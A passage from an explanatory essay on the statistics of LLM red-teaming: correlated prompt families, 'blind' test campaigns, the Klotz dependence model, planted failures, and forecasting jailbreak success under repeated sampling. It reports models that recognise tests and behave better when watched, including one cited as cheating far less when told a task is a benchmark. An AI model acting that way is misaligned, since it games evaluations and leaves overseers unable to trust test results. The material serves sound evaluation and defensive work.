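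A correlation on the log-odds scale differs from the ρ in the formulas above, and the difference grows as failures become rarer. If the log-odds of different prompts follow a bell curve with a variance of 3.67, ρ is about 0.38 when half of the tests fail but only about 0.10 when 1% do. A prompt several times as risky as average will fail very often if the average rate is high, but will still usually pass if the average rate is 1%. A correlation measured on a model that fails often may therefore be too high for one that rarely fails, even if prompts differ just as much in relative risk. A ρ of 0.1 is thus plausible for the running example, though these data come from different prompts and models.

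ρ also depends on how broad the family is. Van Doren and Ford compared broad attack strategies, and the differences between them amount to a ρ of only about 0.06. Prompts that share only a strategy may have little in common, whereas rewordings of a single prompt will usually be much more alike. A tester who borrows a published ρ should check that it comes from families of similar breadth.

### Why a clean result needs a prior on ρ

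When a test produces some failures, a tester can estimate ρ from how they are spread across families. Suppose the 1,000 prompts had produced four failures. If all four were in one family, that family would contain six pairs of failures, out of 12,000 pairs of prompts that share a family. The definition of ρ then gives an estimate of about 0.12. If the four failures were in four different families, the estimate would be approximately zero. Neither estimate would be precise, but the data would provide some evidence about ρ.

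With no failures, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed faced the same problem with defences that attackers almost never broke, and they point out that the correlation is then undefined, not small. They chose a weakly protected model for their main experiment so that there would be enough failures to compare.

The likelihood shows why no cleverer estimator can solve this. For F families and rare failures, the chance of a clean result under the Beta model is approximately

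exp(−p · F · S),

where S is the number of independent tests that one family is worth and depends on ρ. The failure rate and the correlation enter only through the product p · S. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% and independent tests has a 37% chance of passing the running example's campaign. So does a model with a failure rate of 0.65% and ρ = 0.5. A clean result can't distinguish between these two models, so the tester's beliefs about ρ have to.

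Suppose a tester considers values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely for ρ and has a uniform prior on the failure rate. After the clean result, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, much closer to the bound for ρ = 0.5 than to the bound for ρ = 0.1. The result also raises the probability that ρ is 0.5 from 33% to 52%. This increase comes from the prior on the failure rate, not from a discovery about the families. The uniform prior makes frequent failures likely, and if failures are frequent, a clean result is more probable when the correlation is high. A tester who was already convinced that failures were extremely rare would expect a clean result at any value of ρ, so the result would hardly change their estimate of ρ.

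A default prior on ρ can influence the result as much as a default prior on the failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues gave d an exponential prior with a mean of 1 in their analysis of grouped questions. This implies a 63% probability that ρ is above 0.5 and about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it is below 0.1. In the running example, with a uniform prior on the failure rate, it gives an upper bound of about 4%. That prior may suit a small test with many right and wrong answers, because those answers will soon outweigh it. A clean result does not outweigh it, so a tester who keeps the software's default may report a bound seven times the one for ρ = 0.1 without meaning to claim anything about correlation.

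Better evidence about ρ has to come from tests that produce failures. A red team could run the same 40 families on an earlier version of the model, or on the current one with some safeguards turned off. It could also use a stricter judge that counts partial compliance, which could reveal differences between families even when no response breaks the actual rule. Each option assumes that prompts related under one set of conditions are similarly related under another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give some reason to doubt this. When they repeated their experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, a more strongly protected model than Vicuna, request difficulty explained only about half as large a share of the association between defences as it had for Vicuna.

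A tester without such evidence can report the bound at several values of ρ, such as 0.6% at 0.1 and 2.0% at 0.5. The choice of ρ matters less when the conclusion relies less on the campaign. In the earlier example, the informative Beta(0.5, 499.5) prior gave an upper bound of 0.13% after 1,000 independent passes. With ρ = 0.1, the campaign counts as about 494 independent tests, and the bound rises to 0.19%. With ρ = 1, it counts as only 40, and the bound rises to 0.36%. The bound stays low even after most of the test evidence is lost because it rests mainly on the tester's experience with similar models.

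## When one cause can hide failures from every test

Correlation within families weakens the evidence from a clean result, but a red team can make up for it by writing more templates. With a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, a model has a 0.7% chance of passing the running example's 40 families and only a 0.005% chance of passing 80. This works because the families are independent. If one cause hides failures across the whole campaign, the families are no longer independent, and the same cause also hides failures from every new family.

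One such cause is a consistent error by the judge, such as counting any answer that opens with a safety warning as a refusal. The red team's habits are another. A team that sends only single prompts won't find failures that appear only in long conversations, and another 40 templates from the same people will probably leave the same gap. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

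### The blind campaign

Call a campaign blind if some condition makes all its tests pass however often the model fails in use, and let c be the probability of that condition. A blind campaign always produces a clean result. If the campaign isn't blind, assume that its n tests are independent, so that they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with failure rate p then produces a clean result with probability

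c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never falls below c.

Suppose a tester thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe, failing at rate p, or acceptable, which for now means that it never fails. Since an acceptable model always passes, the probability that the model is unsafe after a clean result is L/(1 + L), where L is the expression above. This probability approaches c/(1 + c) as the number of tests grows, which is 4.8% for c = 5%. The table shows the probability when p is one failure in 1,000 uses.

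| Clean tests | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.9% | 27.2% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

With c at 5%, increasing the number of tests from 5,000 to 100,000 lowers the probability only from 5.3% to 4.8%. Keeping 5,000 tests and reducing c to 1% lowers it to 1.6%.

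A long clean run also raises the probability that the campaign was blind, in this example from 5% to 9.5%. This is because a blind campaign never finds failures, while a long working one finds none only if the model is acceptable.

The classical 95% upper bound is affected even more. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.30% if c is zero, 0.32% if c is 1% and 0.46% if c is 4%. If c is 5%, there is no 95% bound, because even a model that failed in every use would have a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

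The intraclass correlation barely reflects this risk. In the blind-campaign model, the correlation between any two tests is approximately c · p, or 0.0005 when c is 5% and p is 1%. The design effect is then 1.5, which reduces 1,000 tests to an effective 665. With that number of tests, the binomial formula gives about a 0.2% chance of a clean result, but the true chance is 5%. The shortcut was cautious for families in which failures are rare, but it isn't here, because the whole campaign is one family and a working campaign would find about ten failures. A shared cause can therefore account for nearly all of the chance that an unsafe model passes, even when the correlation it produces is too small to measure.

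Kaur makes a related argument from information theory. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that someone is testing it, everything the testers observe depends on that policy. Different kinds of test then don't add up like independent evidence, because together they can't provide more information than the policy lets through. In the blind-campaign model, this limits how much a clean result can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe. It can divide them by at most 1/c, which is 20, or 4.3 bits, when c is 5%.

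A single cause often hides only some kinds of failure. A judge that misreads answers with safety warnings still catches other harmful answers. The tester can then apply the statistical model to each class of failure with its own c. A clean result may be good evidence that the tested model rarely gives harmful answers without a warning, but no evidence about harmful answers that start with one.

It is hard to show that c is small. A developer could compare earlier clean campaigns with what users later experienced and count the blind ones. But if it checked 40 campaigns and found no blind ones, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 7% on c. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 campaigns with no blind ones.

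### A model of tests that follow one another

The blind-campaign model allows only two cases, independence and complete blindness. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao use a model that covers a continuous range between them in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and its sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The statistician Klotz published this model in 1973 to describe a sequence of trials in which each outcome can influence the next.

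The Klotz model has two parameters. The failure rate x is the probability that any given test fails, and λ is the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. The probability q of a failure after a pass follows from these two. For the failure rate to be the same at every test, x must equal xλ + (1 − x)q, so

q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x).

A clean result requires the first test to pass and each of the other n − 1 tests to pass after a pass. Its probability is

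(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1).

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next test fails, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n, the formula for independent tests. If λ is larger than x, failures come in bursts with long clean stretches between them. The average burst contains 1/(1 − λ) failures, so when failures are rare, n clean tests provide roughly as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones.

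For a model with a 1% failure rate, the chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.004% under independence. It rises to 0.6% for λ = 0.5, 36% for λ = 0.9 and 90% for λ = 0.99. In all these cases, a long enough campaign would still encounter a burst of failures. But if λ is exactly 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many are run. Salako and Zhao point out that a system that fails more often than its target of one in 10,000 demands could then have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test.

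Negative correlation, with λ below x, means that failures and passes alternate more often than they would by chance. A tester might cause it by mixing very hard prompts with easy ones. Negative correlation hardly affects a clean result. Even if a failure never follows another failure, the chance of a failure after a pass rises only from x to x/(1 − x), for example from 1% to 1.01%.

The model suits some systems better than others. A self-driving car that enters a snowstorm may make several mistakes in a row, and an agent that carries memory between tasks may repeat an error. But prompts sent in separate sessions have no natural order, so dependence on the previous prompt is hard to interpret. Salako and Zhao acknowledge other limits: each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, the kind of dependence stays the same throughout the campaign, and all failures count equally. They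 chose the model because it is the simplest they know that includes independence as a special case. For red-teaming, λ is best treated as a way to express doubt about independence rather than as a description of how one prompt affects the next.

### Adding the doubt to a worst-case prior

Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. As before, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most a goal ε, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most a required bound b. Salako and Zhao add the assessor's probability that the tests are negatively correlated and the probability, written here as δ, that they are positively correlated.

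*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* contains a theorem that identifies the worst prior. For the favourable part, θ, the prior again chooses the failure rate ε. It also uses any doubt about negative correlation there, with almost no effect. For the unfavourable part, it places all of δ just above b with λ = 1. If δ is at most 1 − θ, the lowest possible confidence after n clean tests is, to a close approximation,

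θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)^n + δ(1 − b)].

With δ = 0, this is the earlier formula for independent tests. The new term, δ(1 − b), doesn't shrink as n grows, whereas every other term does if ε is above zero.

The next table continues the example of the assessor who requires a bound of 0.1% and is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. In the last column, the goal is a failure rate of exactly zero instead of 0.01%.

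| Clean tests | Independent tests | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 5%, goal of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| 3,500 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | 85% | 94% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | 79% | 43% | 94% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 0.3% | 0.07% | 94% |

With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence in the bound rises to about 90% and then falls. After 100,000 clean tests, the assessor can guarantee almost no confidence in a bound that looked likely before testing began. This happens because the only model in the worst-case prior that meets the bound fails once in 10,000 uses. Such a model should have failed about ten times by then, so it has become a very improbable explanation for the clean results. The remaining explanation is a model with a failure rate just above the bound whose tests all pass together.

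If the system may be free of faults, a reassuring explanation survives. A perfect system passes any number of tests, so with ε = 0 confidence climbs and levels off at

θ/(θ + (1 − b)δ),

which is 94% in the example. More clean tests can't separate the two remaining explanations, perfection and perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao have in mind a protection system for a nuclear reactor, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. For a language model, a failure rate of zero is much harder to defend, as discussed earlier, so the falling columns are usually the relevant ones.

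An assessor with too much doubt gains nothing from testing. If δ is as large as 1 − θ, here 25%, the tests may be perfectly correlated in every case where the system is unsafe. Worst-case confidence then stays at 75% if the goal is zero and falls from the first test onward if the goal is positive. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to establish enough confidence in both the system and the tests before spending money on a long campaign.

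The fall in confidence also occurs when the assessor has a complete prior for the failure rate and doubts only that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* considers three assessors with different Beta priors, all with a mean failure rate of one in 10,000 and a 5% doubt in each direction. For each assessor, worst-case confidence rises to a maximum and then tends to zero. If δ is positive, confidence must tend to zero for every continuous prior, because such a prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. But the decline can be slow. With the informative Beta(0.5, 499.5) prior from earlier and a 5% doubt about positive correlation, confidence in a bound of 0.1% peaks at about 88%. It is still 81% after 10,000 clean tests, 59% after 100,000 and 31% after a million.

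### Why a few failures can help

A failure normally lowers confidence in a system, but it can also show that the tests are able to fail. If λ is 1, results are perfectly correlated, so a sequence can't contain both passes and failures. One pass and one failure are therefore enough to rule out λ = 1. The worst-case prior must then use a λ below 1, which means a long run of passes counts as evidence again.

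Salako and Zhao demonstrate this with self-driving cars and a required bound of one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the cars cause no deaths, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero. If they cause a few, it can eventually approach certainty, though only after much more driving. Failures on consecutive miles require more driving than the same number of isolated ones. In some cases confidence stays at zero however far the cars drive, for instance if the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt δ is at least as large as θ.

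The blind-campaign model gives the same result without a worst-case prior. Suppose the tested model fails in either 0.1% or 0.01% of uses, with even odds, and c is 5%. After 20,000 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate is 22%. If the campaign instead finds two failures, that probability drops below two in a million, because 20,000 tests should produce about 20 failures at the higher rate and about two at the lower. Even at the lower rate, the tests would usually produce at least one failure, so a clean result suggests that the campaign may have been blind.

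The example assumes that the judge is blind to every failure. If the judge flags two failures that have no safety warnings, the tester can rule out total blindness, but the judge may still be passing every harmful answer that begins with a warning.

### How much comes from the worst case?

Correlation alone doesn't fully explain how good results can destroy confidence. Take an ordinary prior with two possible failure rates, 0.01% with probability 75% and 0.1% with probability 25%, and a 5% chance that the campaign is blind to every failure, whichever rate is true. The probability of the lower rate rises to about 97% after 5,000 clean tests, falls to 85% after 30,000, and eventually returns to its starting value of 75%. By then the clean run is so long that blindness is the only plausible explanation under either rate, and a blind campaign gives no information about which rate is correct.

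Worst-case confidence falls below 75% because the worst prior assigns all of the positive correlation to unsafe models and none to acceptable ones. Whether that is too pessimistic depends on what causes the correlation. A judge that misreads safety warnings would do so for good and bad models alike, so 75% is a better guide. But if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it passes for the same reason that it is unsafe, and it is reasonable for the prior to link missed failures with unsafe models.

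Worst-case confidence is also low because the assessor has said so little about low failure rates that the worst prior can put the whole 75% at exactly 0.01%. If the assessor can defend placing even 7.5 of those 75 percentage points at or below one in a million, worst-case confidence after 100,000 clean tests rises from 0.07% to at least 58%.

A striking result from Salako and Zhao also needs careful interpretation. They calculate a 99% confidence upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure, when the goal is one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is 0.000047. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of only 0.35% to the tests being positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

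A tiny doubt can change the bound this much because the formula has a threshold. For 99% confidence, the probability left on unsafe failure rates can be at most 1/99 of the probability left on acceptable ones. Their bound for independent tests matches an assessor who starts out 70% confident in the goal. After 100,000 clean tests, the term for acceptable rates is 0.70 × 0.37, or about 0.26, and 1/99 of that is 0.26%. Testing doesn't shrink the doubt δ, so the tests can give a useful bound only if δ starts below 0.26%. At δ = 0.25%, the bound is 0.00008, but at 0.27% it is about 0.04. At 0.35%, the formula gives about 0.26, which is higher than the 0.1 they report, though both are too large for a regulator to use.

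An assessor who asks for 95% confidence can tolerate much more doubt about independence, because the threshold is then about 1.4%. The same 0.35% doubt raises the 95% bound only from 0.000031 to 0.000034. A small doubt therefore limits the level of confidence that clean tests can support, but it changes the usual bounds little below that level.

Reading λ = 1 literally also creates a difficulty, because in the Klotz model a system in that state never fails again once it has passed a test. If deployment continued the test sequence, the worst case for the failure rate would be a system that never fails in use. This case is a concern only if deployment breaks the sequence, so that the condition behind the passes no longer holds. This happens when real prompts replace the red team's easy ones, or when a model no longer recognises its inputs as a test. Salako and Zhao note that doubts about independence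 may affect predictions of failure-free use differently from bounds on the failure rate. Anyone who uses their formula should therefore state what they assume changes between testing and deployment.

### When independence is good enough

Independence remains a fair approximation while luck is a likelier explanation for a clean result than blindness. In the blind-campaign model, this means that (1 − p)^n is well above c. The two are equal after approximately

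ln(1/c)/p

tests, which is 3,000 for c = 5% and p = 0.1%. In the running example, a 5% chance of blindness raises the probability that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes from 37% to 40%, a change that few decisions would hinge on. For a model with a 1% failure rate, it raises the probability from 0.004% to 5%, more than a thousandfold. A possible common cause thus does most damage to the claim that seemed best supported, that the model can't be failing as often as once in a hundred uses.

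Salako and Zhao's curves have the same pattern. Early in the campaign, confidence is almost identical with and without the assumption of independence, and the two curves stay close longest for the assessor who was most confident in the bound beforehand. Salako and Zhao also consider independence reasonable for systems that act only on rare demands, if the system and its surroundings return to the same state between demands. New sessions do something similar for a language model, but they don't reset the judge, the team's ideas or the model's ability to recognise a test.

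Car makers rely on the same assumption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines how the safety standard ISO 21448 derives the distance that a car with automatic emergency braking must drive in road tests. The standard's example uses a Poisson model, which treats unwanted braking events as independent. If low winter sun triggers the brake and all the test drives take place in summer, extra miles will not reveal the fault.

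### Evidence that lowers the chance of blindness

More tests of the same kind can't push the probability of an unsafe model below its limit, so the tester has to reduce c. One way is to plant failures, either by slipping known violations among the responses that the judge scores or by running the whole campaign on a model known to have the flaw. If a shared cause is hiding failures from every test, the campaign will usually miss the planted ones too.

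How much this helps depends on how well the planted failures match the ones that the campaign might overlook. Let s be the probability that a working campaign catches them and m the probability that a blind one does so anyway. If it catches them, the chance of blindness falls from c to

cm/(cm + (1 − c)s).

With c = 5%, s = 95% and m = 10%, the result is about 0.6%. In the even-odds example, the limit on the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 4.8% to about 0.6%, which no number of ordinary tests could achieve. But if the planted answers contain no safety warnings, a judge that misreads warnings will probably catch them all. If m is 80% as a result, c falls only to 4.2%. Testers should vary the form and style of the planted failures. They should also have someone outside the team write some of them, because the team tends to plant failures it already knows how to find.

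Checking the judge with planted failures also takes less work than rereading the responses it passed. Suppose the judge misses every violation, and violations make up 0.3% of the responses. A person who rereads 300 randomly chosen responses has only a 59% chance of seeing one, and would have to reread about 1,000 to have a 95% chance. A tester who plants violations can make them as common as they like. Kaur proposes that developers publish how often their procedure succeeds against a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

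A second team can reduce c further if its blind spots are different. If each of two campaigns has an independent 5% chance of being blind, the chance that both are blind is 0.25%. But the teams may share a judge, a set of published attacks or a staffing supplier. Suppose a shared cause accounts for one of the five percentage points and the rest is independent. The chance that both are blind is then about 1.2%, and adding more teams can't reduce it below 1%. Another team helps most when it uses its own judge and hasn't seen the first team's prompts.

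A different judge can catch violations that the first one misses. A person or a program of another design is a better choice than a program built on the same underlying model, which may misread the same answers. Neither a new judge nor planted answers can reveal failures under attacks that nobody tried. To find those attacks, the red team needs people with different languages, skills and habits, and time for them to work without a list of templates.

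Recognition of tests is the hardest cause to address in this way, because every team faces the same model. If the model can tell all the teams' tests from real use, that one cause can affect all their results, however differently the teams work. A reference model that doesn't recognise the tests won't reveal the problem either. The most direct evidence comes from comparing tests with real use, which Hsu and Arnesen did for six models working as agents in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). All six behaved safely less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, so a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated caused no significant change, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results a lot, in opposite directions. What the model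 inferred about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognised the test, and a tester who checks only for recognition may miss this.

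## Learning the spread of failure rates from repeated sampling

Even a campaign without blind spots can miss failures because it sends each prompt only once. In the running example, a prompt that fails in one response out of fifty would pass 98% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled response shows a given behaviour, here a failure. A tester can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting the failures.

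Many prompts that look safe have small but positive elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it failed at least once on 74% of the requests. Olmo 3 7B did best of the five, but the share of requests it failed on still rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

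Sampling more responses per prompt may hardly change the average failure rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. The share of failing responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 responses. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when a program looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

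### When one average rate goes wrong

A prompt is broken once at least one of its responses has failed. If its elicitation probability is θ and attempts are independent, it remains unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. The share of prompts still unbroken is the average of (1 − θ)^N over all prompts. Because (1 − θ)^N is convex in θ, this average is never smaller than the value at the average θ. Assuming that every prompt has the average θ therefore overestimates how many prompts repeated attempts will break.

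The table compares three sets of prompts, each with an average failure rate of 1%.

| Elicitation probabilities | Broken after 1 attempt | Broken after 100 | Broken after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(0.09, 8.91) | 1% | 21% | 35% |
| 10% for one prompt in ten, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The Beta distribution in the middle row is the one used earlier for families with ρ = 0.1, but here it describes single prompts.

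The average is still enough to answer some questions. If 100 users each send a different, randomly chosen prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in all three cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate formulas for this situation and for an attacker who keeps trying one request.

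Using each prompt's own observed rate leads to the opposite mistake. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of passing all 100 attempts. If it does, its observed rate is zero and the tester predicts that it will never fail, but it has a 99% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

### Fitting a Beta distribution to the prompts

Feng and colleagues avoid both mistakes by estimating how elicitation probabilities are spread across prompts. They tested 159 harmful requests under all twelve combinations of three automated attack programs, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure accurately the share of requests that 1,000 attempts would break. They then drew 100 of these attempts per request and tried to predict that share from them.

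They use the earlier beta-binomial model with requests in place of families, so each θ comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The likelihood of k failures in n attempts at one request is then proportional to

B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b).

They multiply this across all the requests and choose the a and b that maximize the product. Fitting a Beta curve to the observed rates k/n would be simpler, but it treats each rate as exact, which is badly wrong when n is small.

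Averaging (1 − θ)^N over the fitted distribution gives the share of requests that N attempts leave unbroken:

B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Feng and colleagues write α for a, so this is their N^(−α) law. The power comes from the requests that are hardest to break. After N attempts, the survivors are mostly requests with θ below about 1/N. Near zero the Beta density is proportional to θ^(a−1), so the share of requests below 1/N is proportional to N^(−a). The earlier formula for failure-free use has the same form, but there a and b expressed a belief about one failure rate, whereas here they describe measured differences between requests.

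A larger a means that the unbroken share falls faster. (Feng and colleagues say the reverse in one passage, but this follows from their formula.) Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, one attack program had a fitted a of 0.16 and b of 0.44, which implies an average single-attempt success rate of 27%. Another had an a of 0.37 and b of 2.14, which implies 15%. The second program overtook the first at 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts would have picked the wrong program as the more dangerous one. After 1,000 attempts, the second had broken 93% of the requests and the first 75%.

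Predictions for N attempts mostly start from the observed share of requests that survived n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^a. If a quarter of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.37, about 11% should survive 1,000.

Predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that uses each request's observed rate. The paper's introduction gives the smaller error as 1.25, but 1.66 matches both the abstract and the average of the twelve errors in the results. An error of 1.66 points is equivalent to between two and three of the 159 requests.

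Errors measured in percentage points look small here because most of the attacks had succeeded on nearly every request by 1,000 attempts. In one combination, the prediction was 96.4% and the true figure was 98.7%, so the predicted share of surviving requests was almost three times the true share. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate the attacker, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

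The fitted distribution can also replace an assumed prior. If a request produces no failures in 100 attempts, the Beta(0.37, 2.14) distribution fitted above updates to Beta(0.37, 102.14), which has a mean failure rate of 0.36%. The Jeffreys prior would give 0.50% and the uniform prior 0.98%. The estimate from the fitted prior has better support than either default, but only for a request of the same kind, with the same attack, model and judge. Feng and colleagues warn that a and b may change if any of these do.

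The method can't estimate the spread of failure rates in the running example, because with one response per prompt the likelihood depends only on the average rate, a/(a + b). Sampling each prompt ten times would help if some of the responses failed. If all 10,000 responses passed, the likelihood would keep rising as a approached zero, and the fitted model would predict that no prompt ever fails. When failures do occur, a tester needs few attempts per prompt. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

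### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues ask what will happen when a model receives many more prompts, rather than more attempts at the same ones. They need an elicitation probability for every test prompt, including those that have never visibly failed. In most experiments, they compute the probability that the model will write one specific harmful text. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, even if the result is far too small to observe by sampling.

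They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny values. It is −3.03 for a probability of one in a billion, −2.63 for one in a million and −0.83 for one in ten. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line at the highest scores:

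ln S(ψ) ≈ uψ + v,

with u negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve, which gives ψ = −(ln n + v)/u. They then convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000, with the others on the line between them. The highest is about ten times as rare as the tenth-highest, and its −ln p is two thirds as large (9.2 rather than 13.8). Extending the line multiplies −ln p by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in rarity, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Sampling a single response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have revealed no failures.

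The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four Anthropic models from 2024, two of them without safety training. It used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

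The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If 72% of them were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts from the larger test sets were more accurate.

Counting only a specific text as a failure is also narrow, since a model can give the same harmful information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half of the time.

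The worst prompt matters most to someone looking for a reliable attack. For ordinary use, the more relevant quantity is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a failure when each gets one response,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail, because many small probabilities add up. To forecast this chance, the method draws elicitation probabilities from the test set and, for the rarest prompts, from the fitted line. With 1,000 test prompts, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

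### Where the fits break down

A Beta distribution gives no probability to θ = 0, so the N^(−a) law implies that enough attempts will break every request. But filters or restricted token choices may make some requests unbreakable. Feng and colleagues suggest a zero-inflated version, in which a share π of requests has an elicitation probability of zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The unbroken share then levels off at π instead of falling to zero.

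π can rarely be estimated from the data, because a request that never fails looks the same as one that fails once in a million attempts. In the example where 25% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.37, about 5% will survive 10,000 under the law. If 10 of those 25 percentage points are unbreakable requests and the rest follow the same law, about 13% will survive. Both assumptions fit the first 100 attempts equally well.

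Adding extra probability at a failure rate of zero may not be enough to make the Beta model fit. Feng and colleagues tested the ordinary Beta model on their twelve combinations, and it passed on nine. They explain the other three partly by an excess of requests that failed almost never or almost always, which suggests a distribution with two peaks. Extra probability at zero can account for the requests that almost never fail, but not for those that almost always fail.

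Biroli (2026) challenges the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli tested small open models on up to 400 harmful prompts, with up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each. If the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts followed N^(−a), the exponent a would stay constant, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Biroli instead models the logarithm of the elicitation probability as a bell curve, which leaves far fewer prompts with extremely low rates than a Beta distribution does.

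Biroli fitted both the bell curve and the Beta model to at most 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. For the two main language models, the bell curve's prediction of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta model's by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The bell curve also did better on prompts left out of the fit. A rising exponent would explain why Feng and colleagues usually predicted too few broken requests, since their formula keeps the exponent fixed. But Biroli tested language models with at most nine billion parameters, and in most tests set the attack's strength so that it succeeded in a few per cent of attempts. The evidence against a constant exponent is stronger than the evidence for replacing it with the bell curve.

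Biroli also shows that repeated attempts on any finite set of prompts eventually stop being informative about the population. After N attempts per prompt, the unbroken share is the average of (1 − θ)^N over the prompts. Once N exceeds roughly one divided by the smallest θ, almost all of that average comes from the hardest prompt. From then on, the curve falls exponentially and describes only that prompt, so learning more about the population requires more prompts. For one model this happened after about 100 attempts with a lenient judge, but Biroli's fit suggests that it would take about 20,000 with a strict one.

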